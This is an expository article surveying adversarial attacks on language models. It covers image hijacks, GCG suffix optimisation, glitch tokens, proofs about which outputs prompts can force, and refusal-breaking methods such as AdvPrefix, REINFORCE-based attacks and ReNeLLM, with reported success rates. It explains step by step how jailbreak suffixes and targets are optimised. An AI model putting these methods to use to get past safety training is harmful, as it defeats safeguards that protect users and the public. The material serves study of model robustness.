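Many language models also accept images, and attackers can optimise an image instead of text, which worked before text attacks did. In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that slightly altered pictures made aligned models produce profanity and other output that their training discouraged. The text-optimisation methods of the time could not reliably attack aligned models. The paper showed that this was a failure of the search, because brute force found working prompts in cases where the optimisers found none.

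In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained images to make a model produce nearly an exact string: whatever the user had written, with two random dictionary words before it and two after. For one image, the reply had to begin with "hexapartite epitomist" and end with "windling jockeyism". Five images, each made from a different random photograph and with its own four words, succeeded 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2%. This target is easier than a fixed string in one respect, because the model only has to copy the middle from the user's message, but the four surrounding words have no connection to the conversation.

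Images are easier to optimise than text because pixel values can change gradually. Gradients predict the effect of small changes well, so the attacker can adjust all the pixels at once. Images also have many more values to adjust. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 colour values, while a text suffix might have 20 tokens.

The finished image attack also still works after conversion to a valid input. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so rounding changes a value by at most 0.2% of the range. Converting mixtures of tokens into whole tokens weakens an attack far more.

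Even if an image can force a string, a text prompt may not be able to. The model converts an image into vectors (lists of numbers), which enter the network alongside the vectors for text tokens. The image vectors don't have to match any token's vector, so an image may put the network into states that no text can produce.

Copying can occur with images too. In some experiments, Bailey and colleagues confined the attack to a small patch and moved it around the picture during training. Words from the target, such as "malware" and "download", often became visible in the patch. The researchers suspect that a moving patch can't rely on details of how the network processes one part of the image and has to use features that the model interprets the same way everywhere, such as written words.

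### Glitch tokens and other hard targets

Strings are most likely to resist forcing when they contain tokens that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data. Developers build a vocabulary from character sequences that are common in a collection of text. If that collection isn't representative of the training data, a sequence can become a token that the model rarely encounters in training. These are called glitch tokens, and the most famous is "SolidGoldMagikarp", from the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Prompts that contained glitch tokens made GPT-3 behave strangely until OpenAI fixed the worst cases.

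Geiping and colleagues came across glitch tokens in LLaMA-2 by accident when they counted which tokens appeared most often in their successful attacks. The list included "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer" and "Webachiv", so glitch tokens seem to be useful in an attacker's prompt.

Tokens that almost never appear in the training text should be difficult targets. At each position in that text, training raises the score of the token that comes next and lowers the scores of all the others, so a rare token has its score lowered nearly every time. Copying the token from the prompt may not work either, because the model has had little opportunity to learn what the token stands for or when to output it.

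None of the forcing experiments described here used glitch tokens as a separate class of target, so how difficult they are to force is unknown. The nearest substitute is the uniformly sampled tokens in the Falcon-7b test. More than half of these were never forced, but rank made little difference among the rest, so rarity alone may not be the obstacle. *Claudini* excludes some awkward targets from its random strings, namely control tokens and tokens that would turn into different ones if converted to text and back.

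Glitch tokens are less of a barrier to an attacker who cares only about the visible text. A model can write "Mediabestanden" as a single token or spell it with several shorter, more common ones. The text would look the same, but an experiment that compared token sequences would count the multi-token spelling as a failure.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of the evidence on forcing long strings comes from models released in 2023, with much less from newer ones. *Claudini* tests ten-token random strings on five models, all from 2024 or earlier, and reports losses rather than exact-match rates.

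*Claudini* includes an exact-output test on a model from 2025, Meta-SecAlign-70B, but the target is a single word. The attacker adds 20 optimised tokens to untrusted input, such as a document the user wants the model to work with, to try to make the model reply "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. The best algorithms written by AI agents succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded on 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the highest success rate was 92%.

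None of the works discussed so far gives an exact-match rate for a string of several words on a model released in 2025 or 2026. GCG and similar algorithms need gradients, so outside researchers can't run them directly on the leading commercial models, whose weights aren't released. Rates on current systems could be higher or lower than the 88% and 57% that Zou and colleagues measured on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, because better algorithms would raise them and newer training methods might lower them.

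## What can be proved about reachable outputs

Unlike a failed attack, a mathematical proof can show that a string is unreachable, because it doesn't depend on a search algorithm. Some such proofs apply even to models whose weights are secret. However, each holds only under its own assumptions, several of which differ greatly from the situation of someone typing into a chat window.

### Counting prompts and outputs

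The simplest result requires no knowledge of how the model works. Under greedy decoding each prompt has exactly one output, so a set of prompts can't produce more outputs than it has members. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^L prompts of L tokens and V^T strings of T tokens. The share of these strings that the prompts can reach is therefore at most

V^L / V^T = V^(L−T)

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, five-token prompts and ten-token targets, this limit is 32,000^(−5), or about 3 in 10^23. A system prompt doesn't change the limit, because the system prompt is the same for every attempt. Including prompts of fewer than five tokens raises the limit by only about one part in 32,000.

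Five-token prompts can therefore force only a tiny fraction of ten-token strings. Even nine-token prompts can force at most 1 in 32,000. When prompts and targets have the same length, the limit is 100%, but the model could reach every string only if each prompt produced a different output. Real models give many prompts the same reply, such as a standard refusal, and each duplicate leaves another string that no prompt of that length can force.

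With random sampling, any prompt can produce any string by luck. But the probabilities of all ten-token strings after a given prompt add up to 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. An attacker who accepts a 1% chance of success can therefore reach at most 100 times as many strings as without sampling, or about 3 in 10^21.

The bound limits how many strings are reachable but not which ones. Five-token prompts could reach up to 3.4 × 10^22 strings. A library of a quadrillion tokens contains fewer than 10^15 ten-token passages, so five-token prompts could reach all of them without exceeding the bound. A developer therefore can't use the bound to determine whether attackers can force a particular dangerous sentence.

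### Memorised text

A short prompt can force a long text if the model's weights already hold most of the information in it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a test of whether a model has memorised a text from its training data. They define the adversarial compression ratio as

ACR = number of tokens in the text / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that forces it

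and count the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. The copying solution can't pass this test, because it makes the prompt longer than the text.

To estimate the shortest prompt, the researchers run GCG on five random tokens. If it forces the text, they try again with one token fewer. If it fails within 200 steps, they add five tokens and allow 20% more steps. The search can miss short prompts, so the true ratio may be higher than the measured one.

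They applied the test to Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotes, as well as some Wikipedia sentences that appear many times online. For 100 random strings of 3 to 17 tokens, and for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained, the search never found a prompt shorter than the text itself.

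The result for random strings was almost inevitable from counting alone. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the chance that any of the 100 strings had a shorter prompt was at most about 0.2%. The result for news sentences is more informative because they are not random, and the counting bound would have allowed all of them to have short prompts. GCG may have missed some of these prompts, although a search without gradients gave the same overall pattern.

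A ratio above 1 is not always a sign of memorisation. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that a chat model asked to count from 1 to 1000 will write far more tokens than the request contains, because it can work out the sequence from a rule.

Instructions and further training can hide a memorised text without making it much harder to force. Two optimised tokens added after the request "Give me a famous quote" were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat output a particular 16-word quote. The two tokens stopped working when a system prompt told the model not to give famous quotes, but a new suffix of nearly the same length brought the quote back. In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model on facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of those facts. After 16 steps of the forgetting training, the model no longer gave any of the targeted answers word for word when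 asked, but prompts shorter than the answers could still force many of them.

### Vectors instead of tokens

The counting bound depends on prompts consisting of tokens from a finite list. The network represents these tokens as embeddings, which are vectors whose numbers can vary continuously. An attacker who could feed in any vectors directly would have infinitely many possible inputs, and the bound would no longer apply.

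Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that such an attacker could obtain any output vectors from a standard transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has at least one input that produces it. On the real numbers, for example, x³ is surjective because every number has a cube root, but x² is not because no real number has a square of −1.

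A transformer is a stack of layers, and in most modern versions each layer has the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

Here x is a vector, f is the layer's main computation, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Since LN(x) stays within a fixed range however large x is, f(LN(x)) does too. The layer then adds this output to the original x, so it can move x only a limited distance.

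A one-dimensional example shows why this makes the layer surjective. Suppose a layer changes a number by at most 2 and the attacker wants the output 10. An input of 7 gives at most 9, and an input of 13 gives at least 11. The output changes without jumps as the input rises from 7 to 13, so some input between them must give exactly 10.

The proof extends this idea to vectors of any dimension. For a target vector y, with ‖y‖ as its length:

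1. Let M be the greatest length that f(LN(x)) can have. M is finite because f is continuous and its inputs stay within a bounded region.
2. The attacker needs an x for which f(LN(x)) + x = y, or equivalently x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x). The attacker then needs a fixed point of F, meaning a vector that F maps to itself.
3. F(x) is never longer than ‖y‖ + M. F therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1, which contains all vectors up to that length, into itself.
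4. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from a ball into itself has a fixed point. That point, x*, satisfies g(x*) = y.

The same argument applies to a whole sequence of vectors. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends from one layer to all the layers together. It holds for both trained and random weights, and therefore both before and after alignment training.

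To get a particular token, the attacker aims for a final vector that gives this token the highest score. Jiang and Haghtalab show that this is possible if using the token's own vector as the final vector would give that token a higher score than all the others. Some tokens may be out of reach even for this attacker. For example, if a token's vector lies exactly halfway between those of two other tokens, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be the single highest.

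The proof also shows that the attacker's input resembles the copying solution. A layer moves a vector by at most M, so the input that produces y is y plus a correction no larger than M. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is surjective too. They reply that the models people try to attack are already highly capable, so the ability to elicit any output from them is still a concern. That is reasonable, but the concern then comes from the models' capabilities, and surjectivity alone does not indicate a defect.

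### From the theorem to real prompts

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the result on GPT-2. Their targets were 20 sentences from New York Times articles published in 2025, long after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of random words. For each position in order, they searched for an input that made the network's output at that position decode to the right token. Each search started from a vector of zeros and used 200 steps of gradient descent. They succeeded with all 45 targets, including a 37-word news sentence, and the process took about ten seconds per token.

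This was much easier than a prompt attack. The researchers supplied a separate vector for every output token, and they could adjust hundreds of numbers in each vector to select one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. They also read the sentence from the outputs at all the input positions, whereas a chat model writes its reply after the prompt.

They conclude that a model's ability to output a copyrighted sentence doesn't prove that the sentence was in its training data. The compression test of Schwarzschild and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the prompt to be shorter than the text.

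Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover attacks such as GCG. A typed prompt can contain only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, and the vector the proof requires will almost never be one of them. Someone who can insert arbitrary vectors usually has a copy of the model and could also retrain it to write whatever they want.

The theorem also doesn't cover text generation. Once the prompt ends, each new input comes from the model's previous output, so the attacker can't choose it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this makes a simplified model non-surjective. The full stack moves a vector by at most some distance C. If the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output vector must lie within C of the first, and any pair further apart is unreachable. However, a real model feeds back the embedding of the chosen token, not the raw output vector,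 so the proof doesn't identify any two-token string that attackers can't force.

Some robot controllers can be more exposed in this respect because they use a transformer that receives a new observation before each action. An attacker who controls what the robot sees can therefore supply a new input at every step. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions is reachable in such a system.

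Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that an input exists. Finding that input could take an impractical amount of computation, though Jiang and Haghtalab doubt that this offers much protection, because attackers need to succeed only some of the time. The attacker must also know the whole target string. Someone who doesn't know how to make a weapon can't specify the instructions as a target, but they can force the opening words of an answer and hope that the model supplies the rest.

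Jiang and Haghtalab take surjectivity as further evidence that developers should filter their models' outputs rather than rely on safety training alone. The advice may be sound, but the theorem gives it little support, because filters work where the developer runs the model, and outsiders normally can't insert vectors there. Successful attacks with ordinary tokens are a better argument for filters.

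### How a fixed context limits the attacker

In practice, an attacker controls only part of the input, because the system prompt and other text are fixed. Bhargava and colleagues proved a limit on how much the attacker's part can change the output of attention, the component of a transformer that passes information between positions. At each position, attention outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Part of this average comes from the fixed tokens and part from the attacker's control tokens.

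Suppose the attacker wants the output to point in a certain direction, but the fixed tokens push it partly sideways. The control tokens have to cancel the sideways part. Each of them can contribute only a vector of limited length with a limited weight, so a short prompt may not be enough. In simplified notation, k control tokens can't produce the desired output if, at any position,

d > k × w × v / g

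Here d is the length of the sideways part when only the fixed tokens are present, and v is the greatest length of a control token's contribution. The largest weight a control token can have is w, and the total weight of the fixed tokens is g, both measured before the network rescales the weights to add up to 1.

With invented values of d = 1.5, w = 5, v = 4 and g = 100, each control token can offset at most 0.2. Seven control tokens can offset at most 1.4, which is too little, so no prompt of that length will work. Eight can offset at most 1.6, so the bound no longer rules out success, though the attempt may still fail for other reasons.

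A longer system prompt has more tokens that contribute to g. If each token adds about the same weight and the sideways part stays the same size, the number of control tokens needed to get past the bound grows in proportion to the system prompt's length.

The bound is consistent with the surjectivity theorem because the two results have different assumptions. Jiang and Haghtalab's attacker sets every input vector and can make the vectors as long as necessary. Bhargava and colleagues fix part of the input, cap the length of the control vectors, and consider attention without the step that adds x back. The cap is essential because the right-hand side of the inequality grows very quickly with the length of the vectors, and for long enough vectors the bound would exclude almost nothing.

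The bound also doesn't determine which tokens a whole model can output. Many different internal vectors lead to the same next token, so ruling out one of them doesn't rule out the token.

### Models as mixtures of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study behaviours instead of exact strings. They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some quality, such as politeness, and define a model's behaviour as the average score of the next sentence it would write. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring out any bad behaviour that has a non-zero probability under the model.

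The main assumption is that the model is a mixture of an ill-behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The probability of any text is then

P(text) = α × P₋(text) + (1 − α) × P₊(text)

where α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt. Alignment training makes α small. A prompt s changes the balance, because text that is typical of one component is evidence that this component is producing the conversation. After the prompt, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

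[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 148 times as likely under P₋ as under P₊. The odds in favor of P₋ rise from about one in a million to 0.00015 after one sentence, 0.022 after two, 3.2 after three and 480 after four. The ill-behaved component then has 99.8% of the weight, and the model behaves almost exactly as that component would.

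The theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, that is always enough:

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

Here β is the average log-likelihood ratio per sentence, which measures how distinct the two components are. In the example it is ln 148, or about 5. The ill-behaved component's average score is always at most γ, a negative number, and ε is how far above γ the model's score may remain. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about four sentences. Making the behaviour another million times rarer adds fewer than three sentences.

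Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. If the developer adds a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to the system prompt's length, much as in the attention bound. If the developer generates n replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(n)/β more sentences, or about 1.4 when β = 5 and n = 1,000. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker has to write more in total.

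### Does a real model fit the mixture assumption?

Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by arguing that training data come from many sources, some polite and some toxic, so a model of the data can be written as a weighted sum over the sources. This is plausible for a model trained only to predict text, but less clear for a chat model, because alignment training changes the model's weights directly and needn't preserve the original mixture.

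The theorem also requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the other component however long the text becomes. A non-zero probability of harmful output is not enough. For example, if a toy model writes a harmful sentence one time in a thousand no matter what came before, no prompt can make harmful sentences more likely.

The theorem doesn't apply to the toy model because the model isn't a mixture of the required kind. A component that always wrote harmful sentences would write ten in a row with probability 1, but the toy model does so with probability 10^(−30). Such a component could therefore have a weight of at most 10^(−30), and longer runs push this limit towards zero. The mixture assumption in effect requires that a model given enough harmful text will keep producing it, which is a substantial part of what the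 theorem is meant to prove.

Real language models adapt to the text in their context, so the assumption may be roughly right for many behaviours. Wolf and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-13B-Chat. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they trained a copy to score badly on agreeableness and used that as a stand-in. When they prompted the original model with text written by the copy, the original's average score became negative after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from the theory. A system prompt that encouraged good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence.

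The experiment shows that a few sentences can shift this model's agreeableness, but not that the model contains the component the theorem requires. Agreeableness is also a mild test, because a model might become rude after three rude sentences and still refuse to explain how to make a weapon.

The estimated β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without alignment training. This finding would matter more if it held generally. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to trigger with a prompt.

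The theorem doesn't directly cover exact-string forcing, because many different sentences are compatible with a low average score. One could adapt it by giving one target sentence a score of −1 and every other sentence +1. The ill-behaved component would then have to output the target more than half the time, whatever the prompt. A component that endlessly repeats the target would qualify, and the prompt that the proof constructs would be the target written out several times. For exact strings, the theorem would then show only that a model inclined to continue repetitions can be made to repeat a string.

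### Restricting control to meaningful sentences

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of unreachable random strings by considering only meaningful sentences. It defines a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text found on the internet, whether or not it is true or sensible. It defines a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps.

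Meaningful sentences are a more useful set of targets than all possible strings, since few attackers want random tokens. Soatto and colleagues postulate, but don't prove, that a well-trained model is surjective on meaningful sentences, which means that each one has at least one meaningful input that leads to it. The postulate therefore assumes much of what an attacker would want to know, including whether a target sentence can be reached.

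They do prove conditions for control in a conversation where the user and the model take turns adding tokens. If the user can control the last few tokens of the conversation, then for any most recent tokens and any desired next token, some choice of the earlier tokens must be able to produce that next token. This condition is necessary but may not be enough.

They also give a sufficient condition. With everything else in the conversation held fixed, changing one particular token must be able to produce every possible next token, with each choice producing a different one. Models that output whole tokens under greedy decoding don't generally behave this way. For example, many words could replace "visited" in "She visited the Statue of" without changing the most likely next word, "Liberty".

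Soatto and colleagues also exclude gibberish from the input, because they consider a model's response to it unpredictable. Bhargava and colleagues object that this makes the results hard to apply in practice. The exclusion limits how far the results apply to exact-string forcing, where the successful prompts are often gibberish.

### Comparing the results

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work connecting control theory with language models, describes the field as fragmented and without a unified framework. The results above fit that description because they differ in what the attacker may input and what counts as an output.

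| Result | Assumes | Proves | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | Greedy decoding and prompts of at most L tokens | Prompts much shorter than the target can reach only a tiny share of all strings | Which strings are reachable |
| Surjectivity (Jiang and Haghtalab) | The attacker can set every input vector freely | Some input produces any chosen sequence of output vectors | Whether a prompt made of tokens exists, and how hard any input is to find |
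| Two-step generation (Jiang and Haghtalab) | The model feeds its raw output vector back as the next input | Some pairs of output vectors are unreachable | Whether any two-token string is unreachable in a real model |
| Attention bound (Bhargava and colleagues) | One attention layer, a fixed context and control vectors of limited length | Some outputs of the layer are unreachable with k control tokens | Which tokens the whole model can output |
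| Mixture theorem (Wolf and colleagues) | The model contains a distinct component that behaves badly after every prompt | A prompt of known length makes the model behave almost as badly as that component | Whether real models contain such a component, and which exact strings are reachable |
| Control of meaningful sentences (Soatto and colleagues) | Meaningful inputs and a surjective model | Necessary and sufficient conditions for controlling the last few tokens of a conversation | Whether real models meet the conditions, and what gibberish prompts can do |

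## Attacks that succeed whenever the model stops refusing

Someone who wants instructions that a chat model refuses to give will accept any instructions that work. Refusal-breaking attacks can therefore succeed in more ways than exact-string forcing, but their success is much harder to measure.

### The probability of a set of answers

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write the attacker's goal as a formula. For a given request, let Y be the set of all replies that comply with it. The attacker looks for the prompt that minimises

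set loss = −log [sum of p(y | prompt) over every reply y in Y]

If Y contains a single string, this is the token-forcing loss, so exact-string forcing is the special case in which only one reply counts.

The set can be very likely even if every string in it is very unlikely. Suppose that a compliant answer has 20 places where the model could choose either of two equally good words. That makes 2^20 = 1,048,576 different answers. Suppose also that, after the attack, the model complies with probability 0.9, spread evenly over these answers, and otherwise gives a fixed refusal. Then:

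- The probability of each compliant answer is 0.9 / 1,048,576, or about 0.00000086. Its token-forcing loss is 14.0.
- The probability of the whole set is 0.9. The set loss is 0.105.
- The probability of the refusal is 0.1, which makes it more than 100,000 times as likely as any single compliant answer.

An attacker who would accept any of these answers succeeds nine times in ten, but getting a particular one word for word would take more than a million sampled replies on average.

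A test that uses only greedy decoding can miss an attack that usually works under random sampling. Greedy decoding always produces a string whose probability is above one half, but a set of strings can have a total probability above one half without containing the greedy output. Suppose the compliant answers begin with ten different words, each with a probability of 0.09, while every refusal begins with "I", which has a probability of 0.10. Greedy decoding picks "I" and the model refuses, although random sampling would produce a compliant answer 90% of the time.

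Nobody can compute the set loss directly, because Y contains far too many replies to list. Attackers have to optimise a substitute.

### Forcing only the opening

The usual substitute is a short affirmative opening. Zou and colleagues set GCG's target to "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and left the rest of the reply open. They decided against targeting a complete harmful answer because many other answers might be more natural for the model than the one the attacker wrote, and because a complete answer fits only one request, whereas they wanted suffixes that work on many.

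The opening has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" likely by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that instructs the model to forget the question and tell a joke. The model would begin with "Sure" and then tell a joke instead of answering the request.

This makes the attack a hybrid. The optimiser forces the opening token by token, exactly as in exact-string forcing, and the model supplies everything after it. The attack relies on the model's tendency to continue a reply in the way it began, which depends on how much of the refusal behaviour is concentrated in the first few tokens. The chance of success by this route is

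p(opening | prompt) × p(compliance | prompt, opening)

The optimiser raises only the first factor, the probability of the opening. If the opening has a probability of 0.95 and the model follows it with a real answer 80% of the time, the attack succeeds 76% of the time. If the model follows through only 10% of the time, the success rate is 9.5%, and further optimisation can't raise it above 10%.

Because the model writes the answer, the attacker gets only information that the model can supply. Geiping and colleagues optimised a prompt made entirely of gibberish that got LLaMA-2-70b-chat to agree to explain how to build a bomb. The published reply lists a few household objects and some vague steps, and the researchers note that the smaller LLaMA models were worse at the task. Zhu and colleagues similarly found no materially harmful information in the replies they obtained beyond what is already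 on the internet.

### Strings and behaviours compared

Besides forcing harmful strings, Zou and colleagues attacked 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, with a separate set of 20 optimised tokens for each. The table puts the results beside the exact-string rates given earlier:

| Model | Algorithm | Exact strings forced | Requests complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
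| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |

On both models, AutoPrompt broke refusals much more easily than it forced exact strings, as one might expect when many more replies count as success. With GCG, the advantage shrank to 11 percentage points on Vicuna and disappeared on Llama-2, where the difference was one item in a hundred and could easily be due to chance.

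The pattern suggests that an attack can break refusals even when its search for a prompt is poor. A compliant answer can begin in many ways, so a suffix that fails to produce the exact target opening may still get the model to comply. Forcing a harmful string requires every token to be right, so a prompt that almost works counts as a failure. A stronger optimiser therefore helps most with exact strings, where it turns many near misses into successes.

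The string and request tests had different setups, so their figures don't show that making Llama-2 say a chosen sentence is as easy as making it comply. In the string test, the attacker's 20 tokens were the entire user message. In the request test, they followed a harmful request, which alignment training teaches the model to refuse, so the suffix had more to overcome. The strings also weren't answers to the requests. A cleaner experiment would keep the request and suffix length the same and vary only whether one specific answer or any answer counts as success.

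A 20-token suffix could also exceed the 56% success rate on Llama-2. When Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests at once, it worked on 84% of requests that the search had not used. It did better than suffixes tailored to each request, which suggests that the individual searches often stopped at poor solutions.

These results are from 2023, and both models are now old. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 13 refusal-breaking attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using requests from HarmBench, a test set published in 2024. One of the attacks, LLM-Adaptive, is designed to make the reply begin with "Sure". It succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 95% of those to GPT-3.5-Turbo, but on 5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and none to o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-Max.

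Xu and colleagues credit better alignment methods, such as training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, but access to the weights could also explain part of the difference. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on all five models with public weights, including Qwen3-235B from 2025. The four models that resisted it are available only through their developers' services, where an attacker has less information to guide the search.

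Models that resisted forced openings were still vulnerable to other attacks. ReNeLLM, which hides a harmful request inside an innocent-looking task such as writing code, succeeded on 68.5% of requests to o1-mini and 79.5% of those to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model complies because of this disguise, not because an optimiser forces it to produce particular words.

### Dropping the fixed target

A fixed opening can be a poor substitute for the full set of compliant answers, even when the search works well. An optimiser targeting "Sure, here is" rejects any prompt that makes this opening less likely, even if the prompt would have produced a harmful answer that starts differently. Llama-3, for example, usually begins its answers with "Here". When Zhu and colleagues changed the start of the target from "Sure, here" to "Here", GCG reached lower losses on Llama-3 and succeeded more often.

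Zhu and colleagues then selected openings automatically for each model. They had models without safety training write candidate openings, and kept those that the attacked model was already fairly likely to produce and tended to follow with a complete answer. They also allowed several openings at once and counted the attack as successful if the model produced any of them, a small step towards the set loss. On Llama-3, the new openings raised GCG's success rate from 16% to 70%, and to 80% when the attacker optimised the whole prompt instead of a suffix. Much of the original attack's weakness therefore came from a badly chosen target.

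*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* goes further and tries to maximise the probability of any harmful reply. It relies on a judge model, a language model that reads a request and a reply and estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful. The average of the judge's scores over the model's possible replies is then an estimate of the probability that the attack succeeds. To increase this average, the researchers use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that learns from scored samples. Each step of the attack works as follows:

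1. Collect up to four replies: an affirmative opening as a starting point, a randomly sampled reply, the greedy reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far.
2. Have the judge give each reply a score from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract from each score the average score of the other replies. The result is the reply's weight.
4. Use GCG to find a token swap that makes replies with positive weights more likely and replies with negative weights less likely.

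Suppose that three replies score 1.0, 0.2 and 0. Their weights are

1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9,  0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3,  0 − 0.6 = −0.6

Each step moves the attack towards the harmful reply and away from the other two, most strongly from the harmless one. If all the replies are harmless, a small adjustment to the formula moves the attack away from all of them. The next step uses new replies, so the target changes as the model's behaviour does.

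Replacing the objective in this way raised GCG's success rate on 200 HarmBench requests from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B. The rate rose from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that retrains the model to disrupt its own processing when an answer becomes harmful. The abstract gives 50% for this model, but that figure covers only requests on which an attack on the undefended model had already succeeded, and the search started from the resulting harmful answers.

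In further tests on Llama 3 8B, adding a random reply to the fixed opening barely helped, with a success rate of 36%. Including the harmful reply found so far raised it to 56%, and the greedy reply brought it to 73%. The new objective also helped when the researchers still used the fixed opening to shortlist candidate swaps and used the new objective only to choose among them. Even random swaps did much better than ordinary GCG when the researchers used the new objective to choose among them. The fixed target therefore weakened the attack in large part by making the search discard good candidates.

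In one run the researchers describe in detail, a randomly sampled reply became harmful at step 7 and the greedy reply at step 17. The affirmative opening never became very likely, and its probability fell again once the model was complying with different wording. If the attack had measured progress only by the opening, this drop would have looked like a setback.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, since retitled *NonTextual Target Attack*. They call theirs the first gradient-based untargeted attack, although the REINFORCE version had appeared eight months earlier. Their method takes the model's current reply, usually a refusal, and uses the judge's gradients to alter it until the judge rates it unsafe, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original meaning. It then adjusts the prompt to bring the model's output closer to the altered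 reply, and repeats both steps with the model's new reply.

In the original version of their study, Huang and colleagues limited every gradient-based attack to 100 steps, a fifth of GCG's usual number. Their results overlap with those of the REINFORCE study for two models, with the same benchmark and judge, though Huang and colleagues used a sample of 100 requests instead of 200:

| Model | GCG, 500 steps | REINFORCE with GCG, 500 steps | GCG, 100 steps | Huang and colleagues' attack, 100 steps |
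|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 40% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 12% | 64% |

For Llama 3, both studies support the claim that a fixed target limits the attack, because GCG did no better with five times as many steps. On Vicuna, GCG's low score after 100 steps is weak evidence that the target limits it, because GCG reached 86% in the other study. The new attack is faster on Vicuna, but the comparison doesn't show that it can break refusals that GCG can't.

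Both attacks still push the model towards concrete strings, but they keep changing which ones. The REINFORCE attack also starts from a fixed affirmative opening, because a well-aligned model refuses almost every time at first. If every sampled reply is a refusal with a score near zero, the judge's scores provide little guidance for the search. With a fixed opening, the attack can measure progress before the model has complied even once.

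### False successes

Unlike an exact match, compliance is a matter of judgement, and an attack can satisfy its own objective without giving the attacker anything useful.

Geiping and colleagues changed the objective to make a list of common refusal phrases unlikely. The optimiser succeeded, and the LLaMA-2 models still refused, but in Shakespearean English. One reply began, "Verily, I say unto thee, it is impossible for me to promote". A test that only searches for standard refusal phrases would have counted this reply as a successful attack.

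Phrase lists can also miss successful attacks. In the REINFORCE experiments, some models refused in their first few sentences and then answered the request anyway. Searching for "I cannot" would mark these attacks as failures.

Forced openings can also produce false successes. In one attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, GCG raised the probability of the affirmative opening above 60%, but the model followed it with a harmless answer that almost mocked the attacker. To find out how common this is, Zhu and colleagues ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled every reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic.

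About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused outright. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but wrote the opening and then either stopped or continued with something useless. One reply in the study answered a request about planting a bomb on a plane with gardening advice, including how to space the seeds in the luggage compartment.

Attacks with lower losses met fewer outright refusals but more incomplete and off-topic replies, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then wrote the opening directly into the model's reply and let the model continue. The outright refusals disappeared, but most of the other failures remained. A weak search can't explain these failures, because no search could force the opening more completely than writing it in.

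The same recovery matters much less in exact-string forcing. When Geiping and colleagues forced a model to swear, it sometimes added that it wanted to keep the conversation respectful, but the attack had already succeeded because the model had produced the forced words. By contrast, a model that writes "Sure, here is" and then changes course hasn't given the attacker the content they wanted.

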